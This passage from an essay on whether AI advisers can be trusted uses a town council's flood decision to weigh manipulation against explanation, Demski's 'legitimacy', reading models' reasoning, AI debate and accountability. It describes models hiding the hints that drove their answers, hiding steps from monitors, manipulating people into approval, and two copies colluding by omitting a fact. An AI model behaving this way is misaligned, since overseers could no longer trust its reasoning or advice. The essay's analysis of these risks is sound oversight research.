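*How much can value learning be disentangled?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can distinguish explanation from manipulation without drawing on human values. To tell someone something important, even an AI system with the best intentions has to simplify, leave things out, stress what will help the listener and play down what will confuse her. A clever manipulator would do the same. Truthfulness doesn't separate the two, because a speaker can manipulate people with true statements, and perhaps even with the whole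 truth if he chooses the order. The only remaining difference is whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. But understanding is hard to measure, and a system rewarded for producing it has an incentive to aim, as a manipulator does, at particular states of the listener's mind.

The essay concludes that no boundary separates explanation from manipulation, although extreme manipulation is clearly different. Its author suggests banning the worst practices and giving AI systems values close to ours, so that they have less to gain from manipulating us.

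A commenter thought that better understanding wasn't even a sufficient test, and gave a mathematical example that can be restated with slot machines. A gambler believes that one machine pays back an average of $1 a go and another $2. They really pay about 50 and 67 cents, so she overestimates both but plays the better one. Somebody shows her a long, accurate record of the second machine. She learns that it pays 67 cents and switches to the first, which she still believes pays $1. Everything she heard was true and she understands the machines better, yet she now gets an average of 17 cents less per go. If her informant planned this, the commenter would call it manipulation. The model does something similar to the council when it gives accurate information about the wall but leaves out the cost of moving 60 families.

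Others objected that if aiming at someone's understanding is manipulation, then teachers manipulate their pupils, and that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. The author replied that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that we have to use some of our own values to disagree with them. Another critic said that the argument defeats only naive definitions of manipulation, and that it would be very hard to show that no definition could work. A third proposal was to define good explanation and allow only that, as a secure computer runs only approved programs, instead of trying to list every kind of manipulation. The author thought explanation could probably be defined, but was not confident that anyone could define it in a way that excludes manipulation.

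The critics are right that a blurred boundary is still a boundary of sorts. The essay's argument is stronger as a claim about relevance. Nobody can tell a council everything about a river, so an explanation has to leave out nearly all of it, and what it should keep depends on what matters to the decision. A map of the water depth in each house and a map of how long each family has lived there may be equally accurate, but choosing between them requires a view about whether the families' history matters. The argument applies fully to River Street but hardly applies to a Lean proof, because there the theorem determines what is relevant.

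It doesn't follow that the model must share all of the council's values. The council could give it a list of things to report on, including residents' wishes, and the essay's author agrees that something well short of complete human values might be enough.

Perhaps an adviser with no stake in what its listeners conclude could avoid the difficulty, since it would have no motive for hiding the dam. But explaining something difficult takes more than stating facts. A good teacher notices when a pupil has misunderstood and tries other examples until he gets it. The adviser would have to care whether the councillors understood the wall without caring whether they built it, but with some walls, anyone who understands them will decide not to build them.

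### Aiming at legitimate reasoning

Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, has proposed judging an AI system by how it and the people around it reason, a standard he calls "legitimacy". He intends the term to cover logical validity and coherent probabilities, and also to recall legitimate government, because the standard partly concerns which ways of reaching agreement people ought to accept.

Demski starts with a simpler idea, endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about something if she would adopt it once she learned what it was. If *P* stands for her probabilities and *Q* for his, she endorses him about *x* when *P*(*x* | *a* ≤ *Q*(*x*) ≤ *b*) also lies between *a* and *b*. Suppose she learns only that Bob, a hydrologist, thinks the chance of a flood this winter is between 30 and 40 per cent. If her own estimate then falls in that range, whatever it was before, she endorses him on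 floods. She might not endorse him on football, or on any subject when he is drunk.

Demski thinks it would go wrong to train an AI system to say whatever people would endorse, because a system that searched hard enough for endorsement would probably find some weakness in how people grant it. Big Brother raises a similar problem for Bachrach and Baratz's account. Demski therefore distinguishes what people do endorse from what they should endorse, and calls the latter legitimacy.

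Demski is especially concerned with systems that learn from later feedback. Suppose a model treats anything people will tell it in future as correct. If it foresees that they will want to shut it down tomorrow because it is dangerous today, it will shut down today. But it could also talk them into approving of what it had done, and count their approval as evidence that it had been right. Demski would train it to disregard approval it had obtained illegitimately. The model that wore down the councillors' attachment to old streets could not then count their agreement in its favour.

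The proposal explains what is wrong with Big Brother's sort of success better than any test of what people end up believing. But the council cannot yet use it to recognise legitimate reasoning. Demski expects legitimacy to be about as complicated as human values, and hopes that people and AI systems could improve their understanding of it together by using nearly legitimate reasoning to correct its own mistakes. He admits that overlooking even some ways of manipulating people could easily be catastrophic.

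People also disagree about legitimacy itself. One councillor may think photographs of weeping families don't belong in a discussion of flood defences, while another may think it dishonest to leave them out. If each corrected her reasoning by her own standard, they could end up further apart. Friedrich needed a standard from outside the community, and Demski needs one too, though he at least treats finding it as part of the work.

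### Reading the model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the council might hope to find the preference for free rivers there. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning reveals what affects an answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. In the rest, the models usually argued for the answer as if there had been no hint.

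This resembles the Commerce Secretary's explanation of the census question, except that a model need not be concealing anything.

Those models are old, and the questions were easy enough that a model could use a hint without working anything out in writing. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued later in 2025 that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it. A model that needs ten steps to reach an answer has to write down at least some of them, and in their experiments models found it difficult to hide such steps from a monitor. If steering the council away from the dam took elaborate planning, some of that planning might therefore show, but a model could leave the dam out without any planning.

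The mathematicians do not need this kind of evidence. OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families of results. If the summary for a theorem misdescribed that reasoning, it would be worthless to anyone studying the model, but a Lean proof of the theorem would still be valid. The council has no equivalent of a Lean proof for River Street, so it needs the model's true reasons more and is less able to confirm that it has them.

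### Setting one system against another

A more promising way to learn about the dam is to give someone else an incentive to mention it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to win debates before a human judge. If one system leaves out a fact that would hurt its case, the other gains by bringing it up. In this example, one system would argue for buying the houses and the other for keeping them, and the second would be unlikely to overlook a cheaper way to keep them. The judge doesn't need to know anything about dams beforehand, as long as she can follow the exchange once one of the systems raises the subject.

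Some evidence suggests that this helps. Salman Rahman and colleagues reported in 2025 that people judged disputed claims about Covid-19 more accurately after two AI advisers had argued opposite sides than after hearing from one adviser. People who already held mainstream views improved the most, and sceptics improved by less, so the method may help less if the councillors already have strong opinions about rivers. Researchers could also check the Covid-19 claims against known answers, which don't exist for River Street.

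A dishonest debater may also present an argument with hundreds of steps, one of which is wrong, when neither the judge nor the honest debater knows which. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in 2025 to deal with this. One system breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it can express doubt without locating the mistake. They proved that honest debaters can do well under these rules, provided that the argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in probability. The proof concerns idealised debaters, and a council could not assume that its own systems met the conditions.

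Debate deals best with a model that has divergent goals, because its opponent has the opposite goals. That opposition must be real, however. Two copies of a model that prefers free-flowing rivers might both advance that goal if neither mentioned the dam, just as the fire chief and his deputy could both gain by inflating their figures. Using models from different companies would reduce this risk, unless their training had given them similar preferences.

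More surprisingly, debate can give the judge reasons that don't count as reasons by either adviser's standards. Even if neither system treats four generations of family life as a reason for anything, whichever one is defending the street will learn to bring the families up if the judge finds that convincing, because it is trained to convince her. This is an advantage for River Street, but it works just as well for her prejudices. If she dislikes the sort of people who live there, both systems will learn that too. Debate can bring out facts that an adviser would otherwise omit, but it leaves the judge's values unchanged or, at best, somewhat better informed.

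### Who answers for the advice

Even if the council has heard every relevant reason, the model may be unable to justify the demolition to the residents, because justifying something to people also involves answering to them. When a councillor tells the residents of River Street why it must be demolished, they can ask whether she would accept the same reasons if it were her street. If her figures are wrong, they can demand an apology, and they can vote against her in May. The model has no street of its own and does not stand for election, so the residents cannot hold it to account in the same way.

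The obvious reply is that people can do the justifying instead of the model. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented an earlier set of results, OpenAI's staff wrote that they took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, although the mathematical arguments were the system's. The council could likewise adopt the model's reasons and answer for them, much as *Chenery* requires of American agencies.

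But OpenAI's staff had Lean to help them. A councillor who takes responsibility for a flood plan she hasn't understood can apologise if it fails, but she can't defend it. If a resident asked why nobody considered a dam, she would have to ask the model. If this happened at every meeting, residents might reasonably wonder whether she or the model was governing them.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, gives them some reason to worry. He thinks people can exercise power over others just by sharing evidence. In his example, Alice gets Bob to reveal his employer's secrets by showing him that this would benefit society. He also thinks an AI system probably has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, could have done otherwise and is not under anyone's effective control. He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear examples of systems that exercise power over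 their users. Lazar adds that a system can have power without being a moral agent. If so, the model could have power over River Street even though nobody could sensibly blame it for what it did there. That is a good argument against letting the model make the decision, but a weaker one against listening to it, since the residents can still blame a council that listened carelessly.

Suppose the council is careful. It asks a second system to argue for keeping the street, finds out about the dam, and learns from its engineers that the rock upstream would not support one. It also hears from the families. The model has advised a hundred other towns, and 95 of them are glad they took its advice. The councillors may then be justified in believing that the houses should go, even though the model doesn't care about anyone who lives in them. A councillor who missed the meetings might also be justified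 in believing this, based on the model's record and the checks others made.

None of this gives the model a right to be obeyed. Even if the advice satisfied Raz's normal justification thesis, it might fail his independence condition, since people could reasonably think a town should decide for itself whether to demolish one of its streets. Darwall would say the model has no standing to demand anything, however good its advice is. If the councillors reject the advice and build the wall, they may be making an expensive mistake, and they will owe an explanation to the people in the next village but not to the model.

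The council could give the model some practical authority. Because floods often arrive at night, the council might order the road crew to close the bridge whenever the model sends a warning. The crew should then close it without asking for reasons, since the bridge might be under water by the time they had read them. They would have this duty because the council had ordered it, and the council could withdraw the order the next morning.
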